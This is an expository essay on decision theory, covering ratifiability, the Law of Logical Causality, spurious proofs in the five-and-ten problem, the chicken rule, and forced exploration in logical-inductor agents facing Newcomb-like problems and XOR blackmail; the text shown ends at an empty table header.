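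Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, argues that only one formal version of this makes sense. Let each K be a possible state of the things the agent's acts do not influence, and let V(A and K) be the value of doing A in that state. The causal value of A to an agent that has learned it will do B is then:

U(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) × V(A and K)

An act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. The agent updates its beliefs about the states on its choice of A, then holds those beliefs fixed while it compares acts. U(A | A) is also the ordinary EDT value of A. By this standard, EDT values the chosen act correctly but wrongly compares that value with U(B | B) instead of U(B | A).

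If the predictor is right 95% of the time, an agent that has decided to one-box thinks the opaque box is 95% likely to be full. It values taking one box at $950,000 and taking both at $951,000, so it would rather switch. An agent that has decided to two-box thinks the opaque box is 5% likely to be full. It values taking both at $51,000 and taking one at $50,000, so it has no reason to switch. Two-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable choice, as Jeffrey wanted. He later conceded that requiring ratifiability doesn't make EDT agree with CDT in every case, and the philosopher James Joyce objects that the reason for the requirement is itself causal. Skyrms's definition supports Joyce's objection, because computing U(A | B) requires first specifying which states the acts don't affect.

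EDT and causal decision theory still differ in Skyrms's Nice Demon problem. A demon that never errs predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges for that act to pay, 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The other act pays nothing. EDT values the acts at 1 and 2 whatever the agent expects to choose, so it recommends the second. But an agent sure it will choose the first is also sure that only the first will pay, so causal decision theory values the first at 1 and the second at 0. Both acts are ratifiable, so ratifiability alone doesn't determine which one the agent should choose.

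Ratifiability can even single out a bad choice. Schwarz recounts another of Skyrms's examples, in which the agent may open one of two boxes or neither. Opening a box is sure to bring at least a dollar, but whichever box the agent settles on, the other then looks better. Opening neither pays one cent. A predictor who foresaw that choice has left both boxes empty, so an agent that has settled on it has no reason to switch. Opening neither is therefore the only ratifiable option, though a dollar is clearly better than a cent.

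### When no choice is stable

Some problems have no ratifiable act. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978, a man knows that Death will look for him at midnight. He can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and he escapes if Death goes to the other city. Death is good at predicting where the man will be. Whichever city he chooses, his choice is evidence that Death will be there, so he would rather be in the other.

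Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that Skyrms's Mean Demon has the same form. The demon foresees which of two acts the agent will choose and attaches a penalty to it, 50 for the first act or 100 for the second. The other act would have carried no penalty. An agent that knows it will maximise expected utility is certain in advance that it will choose a ratifiable act. Neither act is ratifiable here, so the agent cannot have consistent expectations about itself.

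A coin helps the man in Damascus if Death cannot foresee how it lands. Once he knows he will follow the coin, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so neither destination looks better and he has no reason to abandon the coin. If the Mean Demon can likewise foresee only the agent's odds, the two acts have the same expected value, about −33, when the agent gives the first a probability of two thirds.

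Joyce argues that CDT, properly understood, always called for such a balance. He distinguishes what the theory requires an agent to believe from what it requires the agent to do. Demski takes this to mean that deciding consists in reaching a stable belief about one's own action, and that the agent may then take any action the belief allows. The man who ends up in Aleppo may still wish he had stayed. Frank Arntzenius also has deliberation end in a set of probabilities, but unlike Joyce, he counts that regret against the choice. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject the approach because they think deliberation should end in an option.

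### Demski's constraint

Demski came to ratifiability through a case where CDT discards useful information. An absent-minded football fan can never remember which team they support, but when they buy a team's mug on impulse, it is nearly always the right one. They would love the right mug and hate a wrong one. EDT recommends buying, because a purchase is good evidence that the mug matches the team. Buying a mug doesn't influence which team the fan supports, so CDT doesn't update the probability of each team on the purchase. That probability is spread over several teams, so each mug is more likely to be wrong than right, and CDT recommends against buying any of them.

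Demski's rule applies the evidence first and makes the causal comparison afterwards:

The chosen action c must be among the actions a that maximise E(U | do(A = a)), where E is computed from P( · | A = c).

Here A is the agent's action, treated as a quantity it can be unsure about, and c is the action it actually chooses. P is the agent's probability distribution, and P( · | A = c) is that distribution after the agent learns that it chooses c. U is utility, and E is its expected value. *do* is Pearl's operation, and a ranges over all available actions, including c.

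Demski soon realised that this rule was Skyrms's ratifiability written differently. Every mug satisfies the rule for the football fan, because someone who has settled on a mug thinks it is probably the right one. Buying nothing satisfies it too, and Demski found no good way to choose among several solutions. When no action satisfies the rule, he follows Joyce and has the agent settle on probabilities for its actions. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also guarantees that games have equilibria, guarantees at least one stable set of probabilities.

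### Knowing one's own policy

EDT can also arrive at CDT's advice if the agent knows enough about itself. The argument that a felt craving screens off the smoking gene is the best-known example of the *tickle defence*, named after the sensation that reveals the gene. Ellery Eells extended the defence to Newcomb's problem, where the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires takes the place of the craving.

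In *Decision*, Jeffrey puts new numbers to the smoking-gene story, which the statistician R. A. Fisher took seriously as a hypothesis in the 1950s. A smoker thinks there is a 30% chance that they have the bad variant of the gene. People with the bad variant continue smoking with probability 90% and develop cancer with probability 20%. For people without it, the probabilities are 50% and 1%. The probability of cancer is then about 9.3% given continuing and 2.5% given quitting, so quitting looks prudent. Once the smoker learns which variant they have, the probability of cancer is either 20% or 1% whatever they do, and continuing is the better choice.

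Critics of the tickle defence replied that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't know how these produce a choice. According to *Dynamic Deliberation*, Skyrms thought that deliberation by evidential rules had counterintuitive features that undercut the hope that it would agree with CDT. More recently, Simon Huttegger proposed a way to reconcile the two theories by following how the agent's beliefs about its own choice change during deliberation. Khan (2023) extends this proposal in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Huttegger acknowledges that the theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

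Demski assumes more self-knowledge than Eells did. His agent knows its whole policy in advance and is unsure only about exploration, a random process that forces it to take each action now and then, which keeps EDT's conditional probabilities defined. Suppose the twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma both follow a policy of cooperating with probability q, and each has its own source of randomness. An agent that doesn't know q learns something about its twin by cooperating, but one that knows q expects the twin to cooperate with probability q whatever it does itself. EDT then values cooperating at 2q and defecting at 2q + 1, just as CDT does, so it defects too. It takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason, if the predictor can't foresee the random process.

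In a causal graph, the agent has conditioned on the output of its own decision procedure, which was the hidden common cause of its choice and the prediction. Once the agent knows that output, there is almost no correlation between the choice and the prediction left for causal reasoning to remove.

The exception is a predictor that also foresees the outcome of the random process. The opaque box is then full even when the agent one-boxes only because exploration forces it to. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000, while CDT still recommends taking both boxes because the prediction is causally prior to the choice. Skyrms had found no such conflict because his agent is certain of doing something ratifiable, so one-boxing has probability zero and no EDT value. Exploration gives one-boxing a positive probability, so EDT can value it and the two theories disagree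 again. When Death is a perfect predictor, CDT still has the man flee half the time, although randomising cannot save him, and EDT gives him no reason to randomise.

### The law as a constraint on the graph

The Law of Logical Causality removes the remaining disagreement by changing the graph that CDT uses. For an event E and an action a:

If P(A = a | E) ≠ P(A = a), then E is downstream of A.

P has to be the agent's probability at the moment of choice, when it knows its policy and has taken in its observations. Otherwise the law would make rain an effect of carrying an umbrella, because someone who hasn't yet looked outside will think they are more likely to carry one if they hear that it is raining.

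The law makes the theories agree because correlation is symmetrical: if E doesn't change the probability of a, then a doesn't change the probability of E. Let each K now be a full description of everything that is *not* downstream. By the law, P(K | A = a) = P(K) for every K and every a. With V(a and K) as the utility the agent expects given both, it follows that:

Σ P(K | A = a) × V(a and K) = Σ P(K) × V(a and K)

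The left side is the EDT value of a, and the right side is its CDT value in a version of the theory that Skyrms published in 1980.

This derivation doesn't use ratifiability. The law alone would make CDT give the same answers as EDT, including the wrong ones. For example, an agent that didn't know its own tastes would have to treat the smoking gene as an effect of smoking. Ratifiability prevents this by giving the agent enough self-knowledge to remove the misleading correlations first, so that the law turns only the remaining ones into causal arrows.

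### Verdicts on the standard cases

If Death foresees everything, learning where Death will be tells the man where he himself will be, so Death's location counts as an effect of his choice. Both cities are then equally fatal, and CDT no longer gives him a reason to flee. If Death knows only that the man will toss a coin, learning where Death will be still leaves the man equally likely to be in either city. Death's location then doesn't count as an effect of his choice, and he survives half the time by tossing the coin.

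Under this rule, whether an agent takes one box or both in Newcomb's problem depends less on how often the predictor is right than on what it knows. Suppose an agent departs from its usual choice at random 1% of the time. A predictor that knows only the agent's policy will always forecast the usual choice and be right 99% of the time. Its forecast gives no information about the random departures, so the rule does not count it as an effect of the choice, and the agent takes both boxes. A second predictor foresees the actual choice, including random departures, but records it wrongly 5% of the time. If an agent is 99% sure it will one-box and then learns that this predictor recorded "two-boxing", its confidence falls to about 84%. The rule therefore counts the second prediction as an effect of the choice, even though it is less accurate, which makes one-boxing worth $950,000 and two-boxing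 $51,000.

The smoking lesion problem has to be restated before the law can apply to it. In the usual story, the lesion makes people more likely to smoke, but EDT agents who know the story refuse to smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so the correlation disappears among them. Demski replaces the people with robots. Half are smoke-lovers, who gain 10 from smoking, and the other half lose 1 from it. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not, and a destroyed robot loses 100. The robots choose by their own utilities, but their beliefs contain no information about those utilities, so a robot can infer its type only from what it does.

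Smoke-lovers that follow EDT mostly avoid smoking because it would be bad news. The other robots smoke only through rare exploration, and smoke-lovers smoke about one and a half times as often as they do, so smoking raises a robot's probability of being a smoke-lover from 50% to 60%. That 10-point increase in the risk of losing 100 cancels the pleasure of 10. Refusing to smoke saves no robot, so it looks like a plain mistake.

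The rule avoids this error when the robot knows its own policy. A smoke-loving robot that knows its policy is to smoke learns nothing more about whether it will smoke from being told its type. The rule therefore doesn't count the type, which plays the part of the lesion, as an effect of the choice, and the robot smokes.

A reader later suggested to Demski that this works because the agent knows which action it will take. Demski replied that this was not quite right, since an agent using a mixed strategy doesn't know. Someone playing rock-paper-scissors against an equally clever friend can't settle on a throw, because leaning towards one would be a reason to choose another. But they know they are evenly balanced, and can give accurate odds for each throw. According to Demski, knowledge of the state of one's deliberation, rather than of the action, screens off the upstream influences.

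The lesion stays upstream only if it works through the robots' tastes. Suppose instead that it acted after the decision, by making the robot's hand slip towards the cigarette. Learning of the lesion would then change the probability of smoking even for a robot that knew its policy. Demski allows that such an influence might be downstream, which is hard to accept because the lesion causes the hand's movement, not the reverse. A defender could reply that a slip is not a choice, so A should stand for the decision rather than the movement. But an agent that knows its decision has nothing left to learn about it. The verdict on perfect predictors also depends on random departures from the decision, so a defender who gave this reply would have to give up one-boxing too.

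### Argument or stipulation

The law makes the two theories agree by stipulation. It requires CDT to count as an effect whatever EDT already counts as relevant, so their agreement is no evidence that the law is true. When a choice and an event are correlated, the choice may cause the event, the event may cause the choice, or something else may cause both. The law implies that the first explanation is always correct. Causal decision theorists prefer the third for Newcomb's problem, and Howard Sobel argued that a perfectly accurate predictor would make no difference.

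Jeffrey's account of deliberation gives the law some independent support. He suggests that treating B as an effect of A means expecting P(B | A) and P(B | not A) to stay fixed while P(A) varies. In a genuine decision, he thinks, the probabilities of the options drive the other probabilities, not the other way round. A perfect prediction counts as an effect of the choice by this test, because the probability of a full box given one-boxing stays at 1 even as the agent leans towards one-boxing and becomes more confident that the box is full. On Fisher's hypothesis, smoking does not count as a cause of cancer, because learning about the gene changes the probability of cancer given smoking from 9.3% to 20% or 1%.

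Jeffrey himself concluded that Newcomb problems are not proper decision problems. Let A be one-boxing and B a full box. If the story fixes how well each predicts the other, it also fixes the odds that the agent will one-box:

P(A) / P(not A) = [P(A | B) × P(B | not A)] / [P(not A | B) × P(B | A)]

The agent then has nothing left to decide. With a perfect predictor, however, the right side is 0/0 and doesn't determine a value, so this complaint doesn't apply to the case where Demski most needs the law. But Jeffrey's test describes how an agent regards its options while it deliberates. An onlooker who knows how the predictor works can accept that description and still attribute the choice and the prediction to a common cause.

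Isaac Levi would say the law never applies, because he holds that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its own acts. Joyce replies that an agent can have such probabilities, but that if it regards itself as free, it need not match them to its prior evidence. Such an agent could learn what a perfect predictor wrote without changing the probability of its own action, in which case the prediction would not count as downstream.

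Demski called the law rough and said the reasoning around it was far from rigorous and badly needed a formal treatment. He kept the law because useful constraints on counterfactuals are hard to find, and he later connected it with the assumption that an agent's experiments are truly random. He did not specify which events the law covers. If it covers logical facts, an agent whose action depends on whether arithmetic is consistent may have to treat that consistency as an effect of its action.

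## Why an agent has to try actions to learn what they do

Demski's law starts from the probabilities an agent already has, including what it expects from each of its actions, so it does not help if those expectations are wrong. An agent can correct its expectation about an action by taking it and seeing the result. But if it wrongly expects an action to go badly, it avoids the action and never sees the evidence that would correct the mistake. In the same way, someone who wrongly expects a restaurant to be bad may never eat there and find out. An agent that can reason about its own program faces a worse version of this problem, in which the agent has a valid proof of the belief that keeps it from taking the better action.

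### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should take the $10. The choice is difficult only for an agent that treats its own action as one more fact about the world to work out. Such an agent may discover which bill it will take and then have to consider what would happen if it took the other. As in earlier cases, conditioning on the untaken action means dividing by zero, and logical implication lets anything follow from it.

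Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show with two short programs how this can go wrong. Let A be the bill the agent takes and U the money it receives. The universe program simply pays whatever the agent takes. The agent has the source code of both programs, and spends a long but limited time searching for proofs in PA of statements of this form, where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10:

(if A = 5 then U = x) and (if A = 10 then U = y)

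If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to find no such proof, but given enough time to search, this agent always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose PA proves P. A long enough search finds the proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
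2. The first half of P is then true, because the universe pays $5 to an agent that takes $5. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10 and a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 and 2 only trace what the two programs do, so PA can prove this conditional too.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

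Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof contains no error and leaves the agent with no false beliefs. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 yields nothing, and it can prove this because it takes the $5. PA also proves "if A = 10 then U = 10", which follows from the universe program alone. The two claims about the $10 are compatible as long as the agent never takes it, so the agent won't find a mistake by thinking for longer.

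The usual form of Löb's theorem covers proofs of any length, but a real proof search has to stop. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited resources for writing and checking proofs, so limiting the search does not by itself protect an agent from the theorem's consequences.

### Which proof comes first

The example is slightly unfair, since the agent takes the $10 only by default. A fairer example would use an agent that accepts any proof assigning a utility to each action, searches short proofs first, and takes the action with the higher assigned utility. That agent would take the $10 here, because the proof that assigns each action its real utility is very short.

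Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) shows how easily a spurious proof can come first. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which chooses among whole policies.) Suppose someone adds a long calculation to the part of the universe program that pays $10. A proof in favour of the $10 now has to work through the calculation. The spurious proof in favour of the $5 shows that the agent never reaches that part of the program, so it can skip the calculation. It stays about as short as before and may be found first. If the slow branch actually pays nothing, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the better choice by luck. Checking that proofs are valid is not enough to prevent bad choices. Slepnev also describes an agent that acts on any valid proof it receives, and a malicious proof searcher that gives it a valid proof in favour of the worse action.

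*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) attributes the problem to what the agent knows about its own search. The argument requires a step from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find that proof before any other", and PA can prove this step only with enough information about the order of the search. If PA could always prove it, the same reasoning would show that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

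In Benson-Tilsen's model, the agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves a given statement. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible utilities and records the first one that PA proves would follow. Benson-Tilsen shows that it always records either the true utility or the first entry on the list. If the list for the $5 begins with 5 and the list for the $10 begins with 0, the agent takes the $5. To guarantee the best action whatever the payoffs are, the agent has to be optimistic about untaken actions, with every list beginning with a value at least as high as any possible outcome. If PA proved that such an agent would not take some action, the agent would give that action the highest value and take it. So if everything PA proves is true, PA never proves this about the agent. The result applies only to this simple model.

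### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov had worked out a more direct version of the idea in 2011. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) builds it into an agent that also has an oracle for provability:

1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a utility that PA proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found.

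The first step is the *chicken rule*. Slepnev calls it playing chicken with the universe, after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves "if A = 10 then U = 10" from the universe program. Suppose it also proved "if A = 10 then U = 0". The two statements imply that the agent does not take the $10, so PA would prove that too. The agent's first step would then make it take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, it therefore cannot prove the second statement, so the agent finds the correct utility for each bill and takes the $10. Slepnev uses the same argument to show that this agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor fills the boxes by running the agent's code.

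Real agents have no oracle. Nesov (2012) points out in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that the agent only needs to avoid predicting its choice until it has made it. Suppose the genuine proofs of what each action leads to have length at most L. A spurious proof must be about that short for the agent to find it first. Combining it with the genuine proof for the same action gives a proof, only a little longer than 2L, that the agent will not take the action. So it is enough for the agent to search slightly beyond that length for predictions of its own action and do the opposite of any it finds. The agent must know L to do this. A commenter on the post objected that extending the search changes the agent's program, which might lengthen the proofs about it, and Nesov agreed that it might.

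If PA is sound, the chicken rule never fires, and having the rule is enough. But the agent can't prove that the rule never fires, because PA would then have proved its own consistency. So when the agent considers taking the $5, the only situations consistent with PA's axioms are ones in which the rule has fired because PA has "proved" that the agent would not take the $5. This is a strange thing to suppose, but it does no harm here, because the $5 is still worth $5 in those situations.

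Benson-Tilsen is also concerned that the agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge on purpose, and that it might not keep the rule if it could edit its own program. Another concern is that the rule carries over poorly to probabilities. In one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, an agent that takes any action it assigns probability zero may only force that action's probability up to an infinitesimal.

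### Bets that never settle

An agent that can't prove in time what its actions lead to has to generalise from past cases, which logical inductors are good at. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant showed that the five-and-ten problem can trap an agent that uses a logical inductor. Each day, the agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and its utility is a tenth of the bill's value, so 0.5 for the $5 and 1 for the $10. It uses that day's market prices to calculate its expected utility conditional on each action, then takes the $5 if the expectation for the $5 is strictly higher and the $10 otherwise.

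In such a market, a conditional probability is the price of a bet that counts only if the condition holds. A trader who wants to bet that U will be 1 given that the agent takes the $10 can buy one share in "A = 10 and U = 1" and sell p shares in "A = 10", where p is the conditional probability. The sale pays for the purchase, so the trader spends nothing up front. If the agent takes the $5, the shares are all worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses.

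Now suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day it bets that U will be 0.5 if the agent takes the $5 and about 0 if the agent takes the $10, and it is rich enough to hold the prices there. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate, and its bets about the $10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Another trader that knows the true value of the $10 can't make money by betting against it, because those bets are void too. No efficient trader exploits the market, so it qualifies as a logical inductor, and the agent takes the $5 forever.

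Garrabrant proved that *some* logical inductor fails in this way, not that a typical one would. Theorists often use such worst-case constructions because the typical behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse. Requiring prices to be consistent with everything already proved would fix this particular example, since "if A = 10 then U = 1" has a quick proof, but it doesn't help when the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to.

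Keeping the agent unsure of its choice isn't enough either. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a logical inductor stays unsure of statements that PA can neither prove nor refute, but PA can settle what the agent does on any given day, so their result doesn't cover the agent's choice. Someone might instead subsidise traders to keep the price of "the agent takes the $10" above some minimum. The rich trader would still lose nothing, because its bets settle only when the agent actually takes the $10.

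Demski and Garrabrant reach a similar conclusion about uncertainty over hardware. An agent is confident that it always takes the left path, and thinks it could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right therefore looks terrible, because the agent would be insane, with many other bad consequences. Since its probability of going right isn't zero, its expected value conditional on going right is well defined, but it has learned nothing about the path on the right. Uncertainty doesn't rule out spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still make the usual argument conditional on being in one.

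### From the chicken rule to random exploration

Garrabrant's remedy is to make the agent take each action now and then. For some small number ε, such as 1%, the agent first checks the prices of statements about its own action:

If P(A = 5) < ε, take the $5.

If P(A = 10) < ε, take the $10.

Otherwise, compare the conditional expectations as before.

The bets about the $10 now settle on some days. Each time, the rich trader loses money to anyone who bet that the $10 was worth more, until it can no longer hold the price down. The agent then takes the $10 on all but about a fraction ε of days.

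This rule makes exploration unpredictable to the agent without using coin flips. Suppose ε is 1% and the price of "the agent takes the $5" stayed clearly below one cent. The agent would take the $5 every day, and shares costing less than a cent would each pay a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor can't keep making such errors. If it repeatedly prices statements near 1%, about 1% of them are true, provided that the frequency converges. So the price can't stay clearly below the threshold. When it hovers near the threshold, the agent explores on the days when the price dips just below it, which the market can't reliably predict. An agent that could predict those days could treat exploration as a separate kind of situation and never apply what it learned to its ordinary choices.

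Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, about a decision problem of that name, places the chicken rule and forced exploration in a chain of four rules.

| Rule | What it secures |
|---|---|
| If you prove that you will not take an action, take it. | If the logic is sound, the agent never proves its own choice in advance, so it can reason consistently about every action. |
| If you give an action probability zero, take it. | Every action has positive probability, so its conditional expectation is defined. |
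| If you give an action probability below ε, take it. | The agent's experience includes every action, at times it can't foresee. |
| Take each action at random with probability ε. | The agent gets the same experience, with randomness from an outside source. |

The proof rule and the probability-zero rule are equivalent for an agent that gives probability zero to exactly the statements it can refute. Raising the threshold to ε extends the same precaution to unlikely actions, since an agent with little experience of an action will probably have poor conditional beliefs about it. Random exploration then uses an external source of chance instead of the agent's own probabilities. The proof rule lets an agent reason about an action it may never take, while exploration lets it observe what happens when it takes the action.

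### What forced exploration costs

An agent that explores follows a rule that sometimes makes it take bad actions. This does little harm when the worst outcome is getting $5 instead of $10. But if one option is fatal and the agent tries it with a probability of only 0.1% at each choice, it has about a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand choices. Lowering this probability delays the disaster but also slows learning, and the agent cannot safely exempt the fatal option from exploration unless it already knows that the option is fatal.

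A subtler problem is that exploring may teach the agent the wrong lesson, because an action taken to explore can differ from the same action taken by choice. It may take less time to compute or be harder to predict. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone too honest to steal, and is either a superb judge of character or able to read the applicant's source code. A theft that comes from random exploration may be profitable, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or sees no point in punishing a one-off, whereas an applicant who would steal routinely wouldn't get the job. The agent therefore learns from its experiments that stealing is profitable, when this is true only of exploratory thefts. The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is no stronger than the agent and can't tell when the agent will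 explore.

Some people doubt that an agent should need forced mistakes to make good decisions. In the discussion of Nisan Stiennon's *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, one commenter calls exploration a hack and says that natural uncertainty should be enough, because an agent that hasn't finished thinking could still find a good argument for any option. Another commenter asks why, then, nearly all algorithms for multi-armed bandits explore. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly plays a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Early plays provide information for later ones, so exploring is worthwhile. It is harder to justify forcing an agent to explore in a one-off choice merely so that its conditional probabilities exist. Stiennon agrees that exploration is a hack, but treats the source of the uncertainty as a separate question from what counterfactuals are, so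 a theory of counterfactuals can rely on exploration for now.

### An agent that knows whether it is exploring

Stiennon's post starts from the case where a predictor can't tell when the agent explores. One response is to use an early, weak stage of the agent's logical inductor to decide when to explore, so that a stronger predictor can work it out. But by the time the agent acts, it has worked this out too, so it is sure that it will not take some of its actions, which is the problem exploration was meant to solve.

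Stiennon's formal environment isolates this difficulty. The agent receives an observation and a prior, a probability distribution over everything in the problem, and reports the utility it expects from each action. The environment usually takes the action with the highest expected utility, but occasionally it overrides the agent and explores. In the interesting cases, the agent can tell from the observation whether this is about to happen. The prior has to describe the agent's behaviour accurately, but that behaviour depends on the prior, so Stiennon uses a fixed-point theorem to find a prior that does. He judges an agent by the utility it gets and by how accurate its expectation was for the action taken. Its expectations for the other actions can't be checked, because those actions weren't taken.

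Suppose that $10 lies behind the left door or the right door with equal probability, and that exploration forces the agent through each door 1% of the time. Before choosing, the agent observes where the money is and whether it is about to explore. An agent that ignores this observation can compute its conditional expectation for each door, because exploration gives both doors positive probability. But it values each door at $5 and finds the money only half the time. Another agent updates on the observation and learns that the money is on the left and that it is not exploring. If it then goes left for certain, the right door has probability zero, so its conditional expectation for that door is undefined.

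Stiennon later proposed a way to keep the useful part of the observation. The agent uses the observation to learn about the hidden state of the world, then forgets the observation but keeps what it learned. In the example, it remembers that the money is on the left and forgets that it isn't exploring. The probability that it goes right returns to 1%, and it gets nothing when it does, so it values the left door at $10 and the right door at $0.

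The agent has to divide the observation correctly into information about the world and information about exploration. Stiennon's agent chooses the division that gives the highest expected utility by its prior, and Stiennon proves that it then does as well as any agent can in this family of problems. The proof assumes that exploration is independent of the hidden state, and that utility depends only on the state and the action. An action therefore has the same utility in a given state whether the agent explores it or chooses it, which isn't true for the security guard.

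## What experimenting agents learn when a predictor is watching

What an agent learns by exploring depends on whether a predictor can foresee the exploration. If the predictor can't, like the interviewer of the would-be security guard, the agent learns what happens when it takes an action nobody expected. If the predictor can, the agent learns what happens when the predictor has already responded to the action. So an agent that learns from its own trials draws opposite conclusions about Newcomb's problem in the two cases, whether its designer meant it to follow CDT or EDT.

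### Two agents that learn from exploration

After proposing the Law of Logical Causality, Abram Demski tried it out on two agents that take their beliefs from a logical inductor. Before its nth decision, each agent runs the inductor for n steps, so its beliefs improve as n grows. Both agents explore with the help of a statement S that refers to its own price:

S is true exactly when P(S) < ε.

As with the threshold rule in the five-and-ten problem, the price settles near ε and S is true on about a fraction ε of days. No efficient program can predict which days these are much better than by giving each day probability ε. When S is true, the agent takes whichever action it least expects to take given S. With two actions, it ends up taking each on at least a fraction ε/2 of days.

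On all other days the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. The two agents differ only in what they condition on:

LIEDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | A = a)

LICDT: choose the a that maximises E(U | A = a and S)

LIEDT ("logical inductor EDT") is the obvious translation of EDT to logical inductors. Its CDT counterpart, LICDT, judges an action only by what happens when exploration forces the agent to take it, as in a randomised controlled trial. When patients choose whether to take a drug, healthier people may take it more often and make it look better than it is. Assigning the drug by coin flip makes the two groups alike at the start, so a difference in recovery must come from the drug. Exploration was supposed to randomise the agent's actions in the same way, and so remove the correlations that lead EDT to one-box and to cooperate with a twin.

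### A predictor no stronger than the agent

In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box can hold a prize worth 10, and one-boxing means giving up a sure 1. The predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent. It fills the opaque box with probability P, where P is the inductor's probability that the agent will one-box. Averaging over whether the box is full, the agent's utility is:

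One box: U = 10P − 1

Both boxes: U = 10P

LIEDT learns to take both boxes. The inductor has access to its own prices, so its estimate of P becomes increasingly accurate. Conditioning on the action doesn't change P, and exploration keeps both conditional expectations defined. The inductor's estimate of E(U | one box) is therefore close to 10P − 1, and its estimate of E(U | both boxes) is close to 10P. Two-boxing looks better by about 1, whatever P is, so for large enough n the agent two-boxes whenever it isn't exploring. (Demski's proof leaves out the factor of 10, which doesn't affect the comparison.) LICDT also learns to take both boxes, because P is the same on exploration days.

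This greatly lowers the agent's average reward. If ε is 2%, exploration makes it take each action on about 1% of days. It one-boxes only on that 1%, so P settles at 0.01. Two-boxing then yields 0.1 and one-boxing yields −0.9, for an average of 0.09. An agent that one-boxed on every ordinary day would have P = 0.99 and average 8.91. LIEDT could do far better by changing its policy, but it compares single actions while treating the forecast of its policy as fixed.

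The evidential agent two-boxes here, which may seem odd because EDT is usually said to one-box. Demski replies that the usual claim assumes an account of logical uncertainty under which the choice is still evidence about the prediction. An agent may know everything the predictor observed and be unsure only of what the predictor concluded. Whether its choice then gives it more evidence depends on how it reasons about the predictor's computation. A logical inductor learns the agent's general policy, and this knowledge screens off the choice from the prediction, much as in the tickle defence.

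Garrabrant described a similar process in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. Suppose both begin by cooperating and get 2 each. When exploration makes the agent defect, the opponent doesn't predict this and cooperates, so the agent gets 3 and learns that defecting earns more. As the agent defects more often, the opponent learns to expect defection and defects too, until both get 1. The agent sees its payoff drop but doesn't attribute the drop to its own defection, because it treats the opponent's prediction as independent of its move.

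### A predictor that knows the action

When the predictor knows exactly what the agent will do, including on exploration days, the opaque box is full if and only if the agent one-boxes. The utilities become 10 − 1 = 9 for one box and 0 for both, and both LIEDT and LICDT learn to one-box. LIEDT finds these values by conditioning on each action. LICDT finds the same values because the box is full whenever exploration forces the agent to one-box and empty whenever exploration forces the agent to two-box.

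Suppose instead that the predictor foresees the actual action with probability s and otherwise uses the inductor's forecast P. One-boxing is then worth 10s + 10(1 − s)P − 1 and two-boxing is worth 10(1 − s)P. The difference is 10s − 1, so both agents one-box if s is above 10%.

These verdicts agree with the Law of Logical Causality, under which a forecast is an effect of the choice only if it carries information about the choice that the agent lacks. The agents aren't programmed with this law, but the way they gather evidence makes them behave as if they were.

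### XOR blackmail

Philosophers use XOR blackmail as a case in which CDT does better than EDT. In Demski's version, each round has a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the agent 2. The agent can't foresee the disaster, but a blackmailer can foresee both the disaster and how the agent would respond to a letter. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for 1 only if exactly one of two statements is true (hence "XOR", short for "exclusive or"): the disaster happens, or the agent will pay. The agent knows this rule.

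EDT pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that there is no disaster. CDT gives the disaster some probability q that payment doesn't influence. Paying is then worth −2q − 1 and refusing is worth −2q, so CDT refuses. A designer who wanted an agent to refuse might therefore choose LICDT, but LICDT learns to pay:

1. LICDT compares its actions by what happens when a letter has arrived and exploration determines the response.
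2. If exploration makes it pay, the blackmailer foresaw this, so there is no disaster and U = −1.
3. If exploration makes it refuse, the letter can have come only because of a disaster, so U = −2.
4. The inductor learns both values. Since −1 is greater than −2, LICDT pays whenever it receives a letter and isn't exploring.

LIEDT pays for the same reason. Before any letter arrives, though, it is easy to see that paying is the worse policy:

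| Policy | No disaster (99%) | Disaster (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
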